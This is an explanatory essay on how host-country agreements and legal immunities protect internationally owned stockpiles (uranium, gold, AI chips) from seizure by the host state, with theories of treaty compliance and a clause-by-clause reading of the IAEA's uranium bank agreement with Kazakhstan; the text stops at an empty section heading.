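# Host-country agreements and legal immunities for internationally controlled stockpiles

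## What a host-country agreement protects, and from whom

A host-country agreement is a treaty between an international body and its host state, the country where the body keeps premises or property. It fixes the legal status of the body's buildings, belongings and staff in that country. Lawyers also call it a headquarters agreement or a seat agreement, with the same legal effect. Most of these treaties deal with offices, files and bank accounts, but a few cover stockpiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan and relies on such a treaty for the reserve's legal protection there. A government may want uranium, gold or fuel for itself, so the wording has to guard against seizure, meaning the host's taking of physical or operational control without the owner's consent, whether by force, by legal order or by refusing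 to let the asset leave.

The question also arises for artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip used to train and run AI models; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would track down existing chips and consolidate them, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Each facility would be in some country's territory, and that country's government might one day want the chips for its own purposes.

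### Why a body without territory needs a treaty

Embassies are safe largely because of reciprocity. A state treats another's diplomats well in part because its own diplomats live in the other's capital. *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes, 2009), a legal study of the international bodies in the Netherlands, credits this reciprocity with the unusually good record of compliance with diplomatic law. An international body has no capital of its own, so a host that mistreats it puts no embassy at risk. The host is also the member best placed to interfere, because the body is in its jurisdiction.

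Instead, the body has a set of written promises, usually in three layers. Its founding treaty states the principle. Article 105 of the United Nations Charter, for example, grants the UN the privileges and immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". A second treaty among the members often spells out the details. The host-country agreement then adds the practical rules for one country. Only the body and the host are parties to this agreement, and Dikker Hupkes points out that other states derive no rights from it. A government that had helped to pay for a stockpile therefore could not invoke the agreement in its own name, and would have to work through the body or rely on one of the other two treaties.

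A new body gets none of this automatically. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, is setting up an Advisory Centre to help governments with investment disputes. *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists what the centre still lacks. The immunities in its statute bind only member states, so work on a non-member's territory may have to wait for a separate agreement. A host-country agreement has to cover whatever the statute leaves out. The International Organization for Migration has 175 member states but no common treaty on its immunities, so it relies on bilateral agreements that vary widely in what they cover. A new custodian of uranium or chips, outside the UN's own treaties, would start from the same position.

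### Functional and sovereign immunity

States owe one another immunity because they are equals, a principle expressed in the Latin maxim *par in parem non habet imperium*, roughly "no one has power over an equal". A state has this sovereign immunity simply because it is a state. An international body is not any state's equal and has only functional immunity, which covers what it needs to do its work. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) repeats this distinction. Dikker Hupkes gives several reasons why an international body needs immunity: it has to be independent of its members, above all the host; members should stand on an equal footing with one another; and the host should not earn tax revenue from an organisation that every member pays for.

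Dikker Hupkes concedes that judges and governments have interpreted functional necessity, or what the body needs, in different and even contradictory ways. A host that wanted to seize a warehouse could argue that the body needs its offices and archives but could do its job with a smaller reserve, or with one in another country.

Careful drafting removes much of that opening. The Advisory Centre's statute gives the centre's property "such immunity as necessary" for its objectives and functions, and a local court could spend a long time deciding what is "necessary". The property clauses of the UN's own treaty have the same functional purpose but contain no such qualifier.

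### The property clauses of the General Convention

That treaty is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, or General Convention, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) approved on 13 February of that year. It has 162 parties. Its wording also matters outside the UN, because governments have often used it and a related 1947 convention as models when inviting a new organisation to set up its headquarters, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), an appendix to a reference work on international associations.

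Section 2 gives the UN and its property, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case. Even then, "no waiver of immunity shall extend to any measure of execution". Execution means taking property to satisfy a judgment. Suppose a supplier claims the UN owes it a million dollars for generators. A local court must turn the case away unless the UN waives its immunity. If the UN does so and loses, the supplier holds a valid judgment but still cannot send a bailiff to collect the generators or freeze a bank account, and has to rely on the UN to pay. The same rule prevents creditors from seizing a UN stockpile to recover a commercial debt, however genuine.

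Section 3 protects the UN from the host government. The UN's premises are inviolable, meaning that host authorities may not enter or interfere without the UN's consent. Its property is immune from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". The immunity holds against executive, administrative, judicial and legislative action, so it protects against a minister's decree, a licensing agency's order, a judge's writ and an act of parliament. Protection against legislation matters most because governments that expropriate usually pass a law first to make the taking legal at home. Under Section 3, such a law would itself breach the treaty.

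Section 3 protects premises according to who uses them and property according to who owns it. Dikker Hupkes finds that ownership of the building is irrelevant, so a rented floor can qualify as premises, but the parts of a shared building used by private companies do not. The phrase "by whomsoever held" protects UN goods in a contractor's warehouse, but not goods that the body looks after for a company or government that owns them. Those goods would be protected only while they were in a place that counted as the body's premises. Whoever drafts an agreement for a stockpile therefore has to decide early who will own the stockpile.

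### Inviolable premises remain the host's territory

An embassy stands on the host country's soil, although many people believe it is foreign soil. Lawyers long ago gave up the theory behind that belief, known as extraterritoriality, and it never suited international bodies, which have no territory for a building to belong to. Dikker Hupkes compares inviolability to a blanket laid over a piece of land that still belongs to the host. A demonstrator who climbs the fence of an international court in the Netherlands and smashes a window has broken Dutch law on Dutch territory. The police may make an arrest once the demonstrator is back on the street, but they may enter the premises to do so only if the court agrees.

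The host therefore keeps its jurisdiction over the site but gives up the power to enforce it there. Host-country agreements modify this arrangement in small ways that could matter a good deal for a dangerous stockpile. In its 2007 agreement with the Netherlands, the International Criminal Court accepted that Dutch officials may presume its consent to enter if a fire or other emergency needs prompt action and they cannot reach the responsible staff in time. Reasonable cause to believe that an emergency is about to occur is enough. This rule is sensible for a courthouse, but at a uranium store, where almost any fault could pass for an emergency, it would give a hostile government an easy excuse to enter.

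A 1990 agreement between the Netherlands and the International Organization for Migration goes further. One article preserves the government's right to take "all precautionary measures in the interests of its security", and the inviolability of the premises is subject to that article. Dikker Hupkes reads the agreement as a whole and concludes that the article creates no exception to inviolability. That may well be the better reading, but a government could still cite the article in a crisis to justify overriding inviolability.

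The agreement's protection ends at the site's fence. The road to the border, the power line and the airport lie outside it, under the host country's ordinary control.

### Seven threats to a stockpile

Very different people can threaten a stockpile by different means, so "immune from seizure" has to cover more than one kind of protection. The clauses of the General Convention are well suited to some of these threats but hardly address others.

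| Threat | Clause | How far the wording covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A private creditor sues and tries to collect | Section 2 | Names both legal process and execution |
| Tax or customs officials demand payment | Section 7 | Names direct taxes and customs duties, but not charges for public utilities |
| Police enter or search | Section 3 | Names search, and makes premises inviolable |
| The government issues a formal requisition order | Section 3 | Names requisition, confiscation and expropriation |
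| The government bans export | Section 7(b); Section 5 for gold and money | Names export restrictions, but only on articles for official use |
| The government takes over the local operator | No specific clause | Only "any other form of interference" |
| Soldiers seize the site | No specific clause | Forbidden as executive action; no mention of armed force |

The people in the first four rows need legal authority to act, such as a bailiff's writ or a customs officer's tariff schedule. The treaty removes that authority, which is normally enough to stop them where the host's courts and ministries apply the treaty.

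An export ban is harder to guard against. Section 5 leaves the United Nations free to move "funds, gold or currency" from one country to another, though it must pay due regard to a government's objections so far as it can without harming its own interests. That freedom doesn't cover uranium, fuel or chips, so a body that stockpiles them would have to rely on Section 7(b), which lifts export prohibitions on articles that the UN imports or exports "for its official use". The body would argue that shipping out the reserve is official use, because its whole purpose is to hold and release it. The host could reply that goods on their way to a customer abroad are for the customer's use. The host may not even need a ban, because it can keep the stockpile in place by delaying a transport licence or finding a fault with the railway, which leaves the body no order to contest.

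A government can also gain control of a stockpile by taking over the company that operates it. An international body rarely runs a warehouse with its own employees. It hires a local company, which holds local licences, employs local staff and may already belong to the state. The government can replace the company's directors or nationalise it without touching the body's property. The stockpile remains legally immune, since the immunity applies whoever holds the goods, but the General Convention has no clause on the contractor's shares, management or payroll. Its immunities for people cover members' representatives, UN officials and experts on mission, which would not ordinarily include a technician at a local firm. The new management would control access to the warehouse, and the body would have to argue that the change of management was itself "interference" with its property.

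Armed seizure is clearly unlawful under Section 3 if the soldiers act on government orders, since that is executive action. The rule's force in wartime is less settled. Some lawyers think the law of armed conflict displaces it, while others think it is absolute. *The UN in the Line of Fire* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) sets out the dispute. Either way, Section 3 provides nobody to stop a seizure. Many host-country agreements add a duty to protect the premises. The Dutch authorities, for example, must "ensure" that the International Criminal Court does not lose possession of its buildings. Such a duty helps against a mob or thieves, because the host's police will respond. It helps much less against the host's own army, because the government that owes the protection is also giving the army its orders.

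## Three views of what legal immunity can do

The General Convention forbids a host government to take a UN stockpile but gives nobody the means to stop it. Scholars disagree about how effective such a prohibition is. Some think it restrains governments in practice, through officials' habits, court rulings and the threat of a bad reputation. Sceptics think it works only while the government doesn't much want the asset. The Americans who planned international control of atomic energy in 1946 assumed that a host might well seize a plant, and wanted to ensure that everyone would recognise the seizure as a danger sign. They were writing about stockpiles, whereas the other two views mostly concern treaties in general and need care when applied to a stockpile.

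### Habit, courts and reputation

The American lawyer Louis Henkin made the best-known case for restraint in *How Nations Behave* (1979), which the textbook chapter *What Is International Law?* reprints at length. Henkin thought that most law works without a policeman or a judge, so people are wrong to conclude that governments do as they like just because neither has any power over them. New states adopt the rules on embassies at once, and even radical governments observe them, because nobody would keep up relations with a country that "regularly violated embassies and abused diplomats".

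Henkin also wrote that governments that want to get out of an agreement seldom announce that they are breaking it. Instead, they reinterpret the text, attack the treaty's original validity, or find some legal principle that excuses them. If governments look first for a legal excuse, clauses in a host-country agreement that supply one, such as the emergency-entry and security articles in the Dutch agreements, may weaken a stockpile's protection more than a strong declaration of immunity strengthens it.

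Chayes and Chayes (1993), who had both served in the US government, explain in *On Compliance* where the habit of obeying treaties comes from. They argue that ministries have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they follow the rule unless something has plainly changed. Officials who dislike a treaty tend to argue about what a clause means, and anyone who proposes to break it outright "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Treaties also come out of long bargaining within and then between governments, so they already reflect much of what each government wants.

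*What Is International Law?* describes two border incidents that show this routine. In one, two US Border Patrol agents lost their field duties for chasing suspects into Mexico. In the other, Canadian officers arrested someone 200 yards inside the United States, and after an American protest, Canada released the prisoner and applied for extradition. Nobody had to defend either border by force, which suggests that a government can also teach its police to respect the boundary of an inviolable compound. In both cases, though, only a few suspects were at stake, and the neighbour was a state with its own police.

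A court can sometimes restrain its own government even in wartime. *Why Do Nations Obey Custom?* (Cho, 2024) cites *The Paquete Habana* (1900), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the US Navy's capture of Spanish-owned fishing boats off Cuba in 1898 violated the law of nations. The boats had already been auctioned, so the owners recovered money rather than the boats. The court also said that it would apply international custom only where no treaty and no controlling act of the executive or the legislature settled the matter. A treaty gives an owner a stronger claim than custom does, since the US Constitution makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", but some treaties need an act of Congress before judges will apply them. How well a court can protect a stockpile therefore depends a good deal on the host's constitution.

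Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on habit or duty. Guzman assumes that states are selfish and calculating, and argues that they keep promises because breaking them can have three consequences: the other side may stop performing its half of the bargain (reciprocity), it may punish the violator (retaliation), and third parties may trust the violator less next time (reputation). A body without territory can offer little reciprocity, so it has to rely more on reputation. If a host empties a UN warehouse, other organisations may choose to open their offices elsewhere, but a government that is losing a war may not care.

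Chayes and Chayes think a state that breaks a treaty loses more than the bargain. Their example is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, they argue, a Soviet missile-defence system would have drawn a measured American response, perhaps a similar system. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked "a hostile reaction across the board", because the Soviet Union would have broken its word. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the book that followed their article, they argue that the main pressure on states to comply is their need to remain in good standing in the organisations through which countries manage their common affairs. They thought coercive sanctions too costly and too hard to organise to be reliable.

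They claim that states have a general propensity to comply, with no guarantee in any particular case, and grant that states know they can break a treaty "in a crunch". They trace most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. That explanation fits a tax inspector who misreads an exemption or a fire officer who enters without asking, but not a cabinet that orders troops into a warehouse knowing that the treaty forbids it.

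### When the host badly wants the asset

Sceptics start with cases where a state's legal obligations conflict with its interests. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that states pursue their interests and that legal obligation doesn't pull them into acting against those interests. They think treaties can still help by spelling out what counts as cooperation and what counts as cheating. Two states that expect to deal with each other for years may both keep to a treaty because each would lose by ending the arrangement. But many apparent cases of obedience are, in their view, coincidences of interest. One of their examples is the custom behind *The Paquete Habana*, that navies don't capture coastal fishing boats. They argue that navies mostly left the boats alone because they were hardly worth taking, and did take them when there was a military reason.

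This argument weakens the case for relying on the good record of diplomatic and UN premises. Most host governments have no use for an organisation's files, so they lose nothing by leaving them alone, and people credit the treaty. A government deciding whether to seize an asset weighs its value against the consequences of taking it. Immunity can make those consequences worse, because the seizure also breaches a treaty, but it doesn't reduce the asset's value, which can rise very fast in a fuel shortage or a war.

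Chayes and Chayes object that the theory is hard to test. Modern sceptics count a good reputation among a state's interests, so if a government keeps a promise that hurts its other interests, the sceptic can always say that it must have valued its reputation more. Chayes and Chayes admit that their own view is also hard to test. Henkin wrote, in an often repeated line, that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", but they know of nobody who has supplied the numbers. They ask how one would score Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia and invaded Iran and Kuwait. Counting the years in which a host government didn't take the asset won't settle the argument. Cases in which it had an evident reason to do so, such as a shortage or a war, are more informative.

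The owner's bargaining position can also weaken over time. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company opens a mine, the host wants the investment and the company can take its money elsewhere, so it gets good terms, such as low taxes, a long lease and a promise not to expropriate. Once the mine is producing, the company can't move it, and local engineers are learning to run it. The host no longer needs to be generous, so it demands a new deal or takes the mine. In a passage that Chayes and Chayes quote, Machiavelli similarly wrote that a ruler need not keep faith "when the reasons that made him promise are no longer relevant".

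An international body is in a similar position. It can compare several hosts before it ships anything, but afterwards it needs the host's cooperation to get its property out. The parallel isn't exact, because uranium and chips can be moved and the body's member states may have other ways to put pressure on the host. Vernon's logic still suggests that the body should get its guarantees, including the right to remove its property, before the first shipment arrives.

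Legal protection can still help owners obtain compensation after a state takes their property, as it did for oil companies in Libya. After taking power in a 1969 coup, Muammar Qaddafi nationalised valuable holdings of foreign oil companies. Their long-term agreements with the previous government entitled them to arbitration, but Qaddafi maintained that the nationalisation decree had invalidated those provisions too. Arbitrators in three separate cases rejected this argument and ruled against Libya, which apparently refused to pay at first and then settled for tens of millions of dollars. *What Is International Law?* explains that if Libya had not settled, the companies could have tried to seize Libyan oil, bank accounts or aircraft in the many countries that enforce such awards.

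So the seizure became a debt under the law. An oil company may be able to accept money instead of its property, but a payment years later doesn't help the owners of a dangerous stockpile, who want it back or at least want nobody to use it.

### Seizure as an alarm

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the State Department asked five consultants how to prevent an atomic arms race. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority alone would own and run the dangerous parts of the industry: uranium mines, the reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that separate bomb-grade uranium. The report is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee overseeing the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired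 the consultants. The Authority's plants would have stood inside countries that might one day seize them.

The consultants did not think guards could prevent this, because the host's army would overwhelm any UN force, which could be "little more than a token". They proposed instead that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a country that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over countries with similar ones. The Authority would keep stocks small and, as far as practicable, unsuitable for bombs, either by holding them in low concentrations or by denaturing them, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element that ordinary chemistry could not separate out. Engineers would design the plants to be as safe as possible. If all this held, a seizure would bring "no immediate tactical advantage" and would be "an instantaneous dramatic danger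 signal". Other countries would have a year or more to prepare before the seizing state could make enough weapons to influence a war.

International ownership made the signal so clear. If countries could run their own plutonium reactors for electricity, subject to inspection, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the plutonium. When only the Authority may run such a reactor, anyone else who builds one has broken the rule, whatever the explanation. The consultants could imagine no "clearer sign of danger" than interference with an international plant.

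An immunity clause can similarly help foreign governments recognize a wrongful removal of goods from a stockpile. A government that removes goods from a private warehouse may be collecting a tax, enforcing a debt or dealing with a safety hazard, and foreign governments can spend weeks wondering which. If the treaty rules out all of those grounds, the removal is immediately a breach. Exceptions weaken both this warning and the restraint on the host because they let the host offer an innocent explanation and give other governments an excuse to believe it.

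The consultants wrote that, after the alarm, the plan would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". They expected that one country's seizure might lead others to take the international plants on their own soil. This reciprocity restores some of the mutual restraint that protects embassies and that a lone international body lacks, but it also means that a single breach could bring down the whole system.

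Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, wanted more than a warning. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and added penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". The offences included seizing the Authority's plants or other property and, separately, wilfully interfering with its activities. The second offence would presumably have covered a host that blocked the gates without formally taking anything. Baruch was also less comfortable about the timetable, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought the public had overestimated how much safety denaturing provided.

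Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment. Baruch insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but the Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto. It also wanted a ban on the bomb before anything else, while the Americans wanted controls first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Authority never had plants that a host could seize, so the theory behind the alarm was not tested.

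*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) offers some discouraging evidence from another field in its discussion of the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan broke the treaty repeatedly, and often in secret. The United States missed most of these violations, and where American officials did know or suspect, domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. Two American aircraft carriers were themselves about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. Soldiers in a UN warehouse are much harder to hide than an overweight cruiser, so a seizure should at least get noticed, but failure to notice violations was only part of the problem in the naval case.

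### Why a good record can mislead

Downs and colleagues cite the naval treaty in a wider attack on the optimism of Chayes and Chayes. They accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that formal punishment is rare, but deny that this proves punishment unnecessary. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

Governments choose which treaties to sign. If they sign only those they would have obeyed anyway, they will have an excellent record of compliance, but the record will show very little about what a treaty can make a government do. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Suppose a school district cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent, and a school board member hears few mistakes at concerts there or in a district that made no cuts. This doesn't show that rehearsals are a waste of money, because the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music.

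In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, each has a foreign-owned stockpile on its soil. Eighty have no use for the goods and would never take them, while twenty would take them in a crisis. All 100 are offered an immunity treaty. Most of the eighty sign, since they give up nothing by doing so, and most of the twenty do not. Even if the treaty has no effect on anyone's conduct, signatories will take the goods less often than non-signatories in a crisis.

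| | Would never take the goods | Would take them in a crisis | Leave the goods alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 governments that signed | 76 | 4 | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| 20 governments that did not sign | 4 | 16 | 4 of 20 (20%) |

In this example, the treaty has no effect, yet 95 percent of the governments that signed it comply, compared with 20 percent of those that stayed out. Its lack of effect is visible when only the twenty tempted governments are compared, because the four that signed and the sixteen that did not all took the goods.

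Political scientists have used data to argue about whether legal commitments constrain governments. Beth Simmons observed in a review of the field that scholars had grown less interested in labelling their schools and more interested in testing specific mechanisms. Simmons had earlier studied a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and found that governments which made it were less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005 Jana von Stein reanalysed the case with a method meant to allow for the unobserved reasons why governments make the promise, and most of the effect disappeared. Von Stein concluded that the commitment mainly screened governments and did little to constrain them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can do both. They criticised von Stein's statistical assumptions, compared signers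 with similar non-signers, and found an effect close to the original one.

The exchange didn't produce an agreed figure, and currency rules are very different from arrangements for storing uranium. But screening by itself has some value to the owner of a stockpile. If governments that expect to want the goods refuse strict terms, asking for those terms is one way to find a safer host. It won't help much if the government changes its mind or is replaced ten years later.

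Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper treaties need heavier penalties because they create more temptation to cheat. They define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and each promises to cut them. If one cheats, the other can respond by abandoning the deal. The threat of abandoning it for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of abandoning it forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent, because with larger cuts a country gains more by cheating now than it stands to lose later.

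Much the same arithmetic applies to a host. Suppose that hosting a stockpile is worth $10 million a year to a government in fees, jobs and goodwill, and that it would lose this from the following year if it seized the goods. Downs and colleagues count a benefit one period ahead at 95 percent of its value today. On that footing, losing the benefit for *n* years costs the host, in millions of dollars:

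10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

A two-year loss would cost the host about $18.5 million, and a permanent one $190 million. To deter the host from taking a stockpile worth $100 million to it, the threatened loss would therefore have to last at least 15 years. Even a permanent loss would not protect a stockpile worth $200 million, so the owner would have to find some other penalty or make the goods less useful to whoever takes them.

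The historical evidence for the theory is mixed, as Downs and colleagues partly concede. Several famous agreements were shallow. The second round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. As world trade rules and European integration deepened, enforcement grew stronger. But treaties at the end of the Cold War abolished a whole class of missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have resisted them was disappearing. They may be right, but this explanation also conveniently dismisses the best counterexamples to their theory.

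The depth of a host-country agreement can also change after it is signed. An agreement to leave a fuel stockpile alone requires almost nothing of the host while fuel is cheap. If war or an embargo cuts off supplies, the same agreement requires a real sacrifice, which the government may never have expected to make. Such cases at least partly avoid the selection problem, because the temptation to take the fuel arose after the host had signed.

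### What would settle the disagreement

Four questions divide the three views, and the evidence can bear on all of them.

The three views differ on how much it matters if an agreement leaves the host a lawful way into the stockpile. If Henkin is right that governments look for legal cover, the exceptions and termination clauses deserve as much attention as the immunity itself. A sceptic would expect a determined government to enter without cover. If immunity serves as an alarm, a gap in the text is serious whether or not governments need cover, because other governments can't treat a lawful entry as a danger signal.

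Immunity is tested only when the host wants the asset. Decades of calm at an office building are therefore weak evidence, and the same will be true of the IAEA's LEU Bank in Kazakhstan unless Kazakhstan at some point wants the fuel for itself. A single case of a government that needed the goods, could have taken them, and held back, apparently because of the treaty, would be stronger evidence, although a powerful owner might also have deterred it.

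Guzman's argument and the idea of an alarm both depend on a breach bringing a response. That response must harm the host more than the asset is worth to it, but it need not be military or even collective. Protests alone, like those that followed Israel's demolition of a UN compound in East Jerusalem, would have to badly damage a government's standing to meet that test.

AI chips may differ in two ways from the assets that treaties have protected so far. The planners of 1946 counted on a year or more between the seizure of a plant and a useful number of bombs. A working data centre might be useful to its new owner within days, which would leave other governments far less time to act. On the other hand, chips age quickly and need spare parts, software and eventual replacement, so a host that seized them might still depend on foreign suppliers, unlike a host that seized a gold reserve.

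## The IAEA uranium bank in Kazakhstan, clause by clause

The LEU Bank is a stock of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) that the IAEA owns and keeps at a factory in Oskemen, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Most nuclear power stations run on LEU. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share to a few percent for reactors or to around 90 percent for bombs. The bank is probably the closest thing to the internationally owned stockpiles that the American consultants proposed in 1946. Its lawyers drafted the host-country agreement with a stockpile in mind, so it covers several dangers that the General Convention doesn't mention.

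### A supplier of last resort

A country with reactors but no enrichment plant depends on a few foreign suppliers, who might cut it off in a political quarrel. That risk gives it a reason to build its own plant, which could also make material for bombs. A fuel reserve that no single supplier controls would weaken that reason. Governments, companies and one non-governmental organisation made twelve proposals of this general kind between May 2006 and October 2007, according to a chapter by the Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011). Some countries without enrichment plants suspected the suppliers of forming a cartel, so the surviving proposals left participation voluntary and did not ask customers to give up enrichment.

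Sam Nunn, a former US senator who led the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed an IAEA bank in 2006 (The Astana Times, *Talks over IAEA Nuclear Fuel Bank in Kazakhstan Near Completion*). Donors eventually gave about $150 million, which NS Energy described as covering the full cost of setting up and running the bank. AsiaNews (2015) listed the contributions: $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, $49 million from the United States, $25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway.

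The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following year. After negotiations, the two sides signed the host-country agreement on 27 August 2015. Kazakhstan ratified it by a law of 22 December 2016, *On the ratification of the Agreement*, and it came into force on 31 January 2017. Orano of France and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, won the tender to supply the uranium. The bank began operating on 10 December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported that no country had yet asked for any of the bank's uranium.

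The uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants and fuel factories use, in standard steel cylinders called 30B. The agreement allows at most 60 full cylinders, and the bank is nearly at that limit. Each cylinder holds about 1,550 kilograms of uranium, so the limit is roughly 93 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan approves an agreement with IAEA to create an LEU reserve* (2015).

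### What belongs to the IAEA

The two sides signed the agreement in English, Kazakh and Russian, and the English text prevails if the versions differ. The IAEA has also published an official French translation, *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017).

The IAEA owns the uranium, and Article IV also recognises its legal possession and control. The definition of IAEA property covers what the agency owns and whatever it holds or administers for its work, so unlike the General Convention, it would protect other people's goods in the agency's care.

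Article IV repeats the property clauses of the General Convention almost word for word, including the bar on requisition and confiscation and the rule that a waiver of immunity does not extend to measures of execution.

The storage building belongs to the Kazakh side, which provides it for the IAEA's exclusive use. The IAEA agreement lists three things as inviolable: the agency's representative office, the uranium, and the "bank", which the definitions describe as the physical stock. The building is not on the list, though Kazakhstan separately promises to restrict entry to it. The omission may matter little in practice, because nobody can reach the cylinders without entering the building. But inviolability normally attaches to a place, and here it attaches mainly to goods, so it should still cover the cylinders if someone moves them to another building.

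Under Article IV, Kazakhstan recognises the IAEA's "jurisdiction and control" (translated from the French) over the office, but only its control and legal possession of the uranium. Kazakh law applies to both unless the agreement provides otherwise, and Kazakh courts can hear cases about what people do there, subject to the immunities.

In 2011 it was not obvious that the bank would be under its host's law. Zoryana Vovchok, a policy officer at the IAEA, contributed a study to Yudin's volume, covering the laws a host would need. One section dealt with the "extraterritoriality of the IAEA LEU bank" and another with how this would fit with the host's duties on safety and physical protection. The 2015 agreement instead left the site under Kazakh law and listed exceptions, much as host-country agreements for offices do. This has a practical advantage, because a nuclear store needs a licensing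 authority, inspectors, a fire service and rules on liability. Kazakhstan already had these, whereas the IAEA would have had to create them for one building.

### Three ways in without consent

Ordinarily nobody may reach the uranium without the consent of the IAEA's director general, on conditions that the director general accepts. Article IV makes three exceptions:

- Kazakh regulators may enter to carry out the inspections for which they are responsible.
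- The company that runs the store may enter to do its work under its technical agreement with the IAEA.
- Kazakhstan may enter in an emergency or a danger, or when one threatens, if it needs to act without delay.

The first two are hard to avoid if the host licenses the store and a local company runs it. The emergency exception is reasonable because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to produce hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous and corrosive gas. If a cylinder leaks, firefighters shouldn't have to wait for the IAEA's permission.

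Still, this exception is wider than the one the International Criminal Court accepted in the Netherlands, because Kazakh officials don't have to try to reach the IAEA's staff first. The IAEA agreement also doesn't specify who decides whether an emergency exists, so in practice the Kazakh authorities decide at the time, and arbitrators might review the decision much later.

An emergency would not entitle Kazakhstan to take the cylinders and keep them. The three exceptions allow entry without consent, but the ban on requisition and confiscation has no emergency exception. Moving a cylinder to a safer building during a fire would presumably be allowed, but refusing to return it afterwards would be interference with the agency's property. The arrival of soldiers or inspectors at the store may therefore be ambiguous to anyone who relies on a breach of immunity as a warning of seizure. A clear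 breach would come later, when the uranium is taken away or IAEA staff can't get in to check on it.

The agreement includes rules meant to shorten that period of doubt. The operator must record every entry under the exceptions and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible. IAEA officials have access to the stock at any time, although they must follow the safety and security rules, and Kazakhstan may send someone with them. If Kazakhstan kept them out after an emergency had passed, other governments would have good reason to doubt its explanation.

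### Kazakh guards and IAEA cameras

The IAEA has no guard force at Oskemen. Article XIII requires the Kazakh authorities to keep unauthorised people out of the bank, prevent disorder in the immediate area and provide any police or other protection needed to do so. Article XIV also makes them responsible for safety and security inside the bank. They must apply the IAEA's safety requirements and security recommendations, changing Kazakh law if necessary, and the agency may send review missions to check whether they do.

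All of this is useful against thieves, saboteurs and a hostile crowd, but not against the host government. The same is true of the Dutch duty to protect the International Criminal Court's buildings.

The IAEA may put its own locks and seals on its property and install equipment to check that the stock and the building are constantly protected from natural hazards, unauthorised removal, damage, sabotage and forcible seizure. Kazakhstan must help install and maintain the equipment. Installing it does not make the agency responsible for security, so Kazakhstan would still be responsible if someone stole a cylinder in view of an IAEA camera.

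The mention of forcible seizure comes from Article IX(H) of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, which makes the agency responsible for storing and protecting the nuclear material in its possession and lists almost the same dangers. At Oskemen, the agency relies on the host's promise of protection and on equipment that would show a seizure in progress, because it can't defend the material by force itself. A seal on a cylinder reveals that someone has opened it but doesn't prevent them from doing so. The host could also end the monitoring by removing the equipment, as governments elsewhere have done with IAEA devices.

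Article IX(H) also requires the agency to spread its enriched uranium and plutonium geographically, so that large amounts don't accumulate in one country or region, much as the consultants of 1946 had proposed. The LEU Bank is in one building in one country, although the board's 2010 decision had allowed for a "Host State or States". The Statute doesn't define a large amount, but ninety tonnes is small compared with the needs of the 440 reactors that were running worldwide in 2011, so the arrangement may well comply. However, the agency has no other stock of its own to use if it loses this one.

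### The local operator

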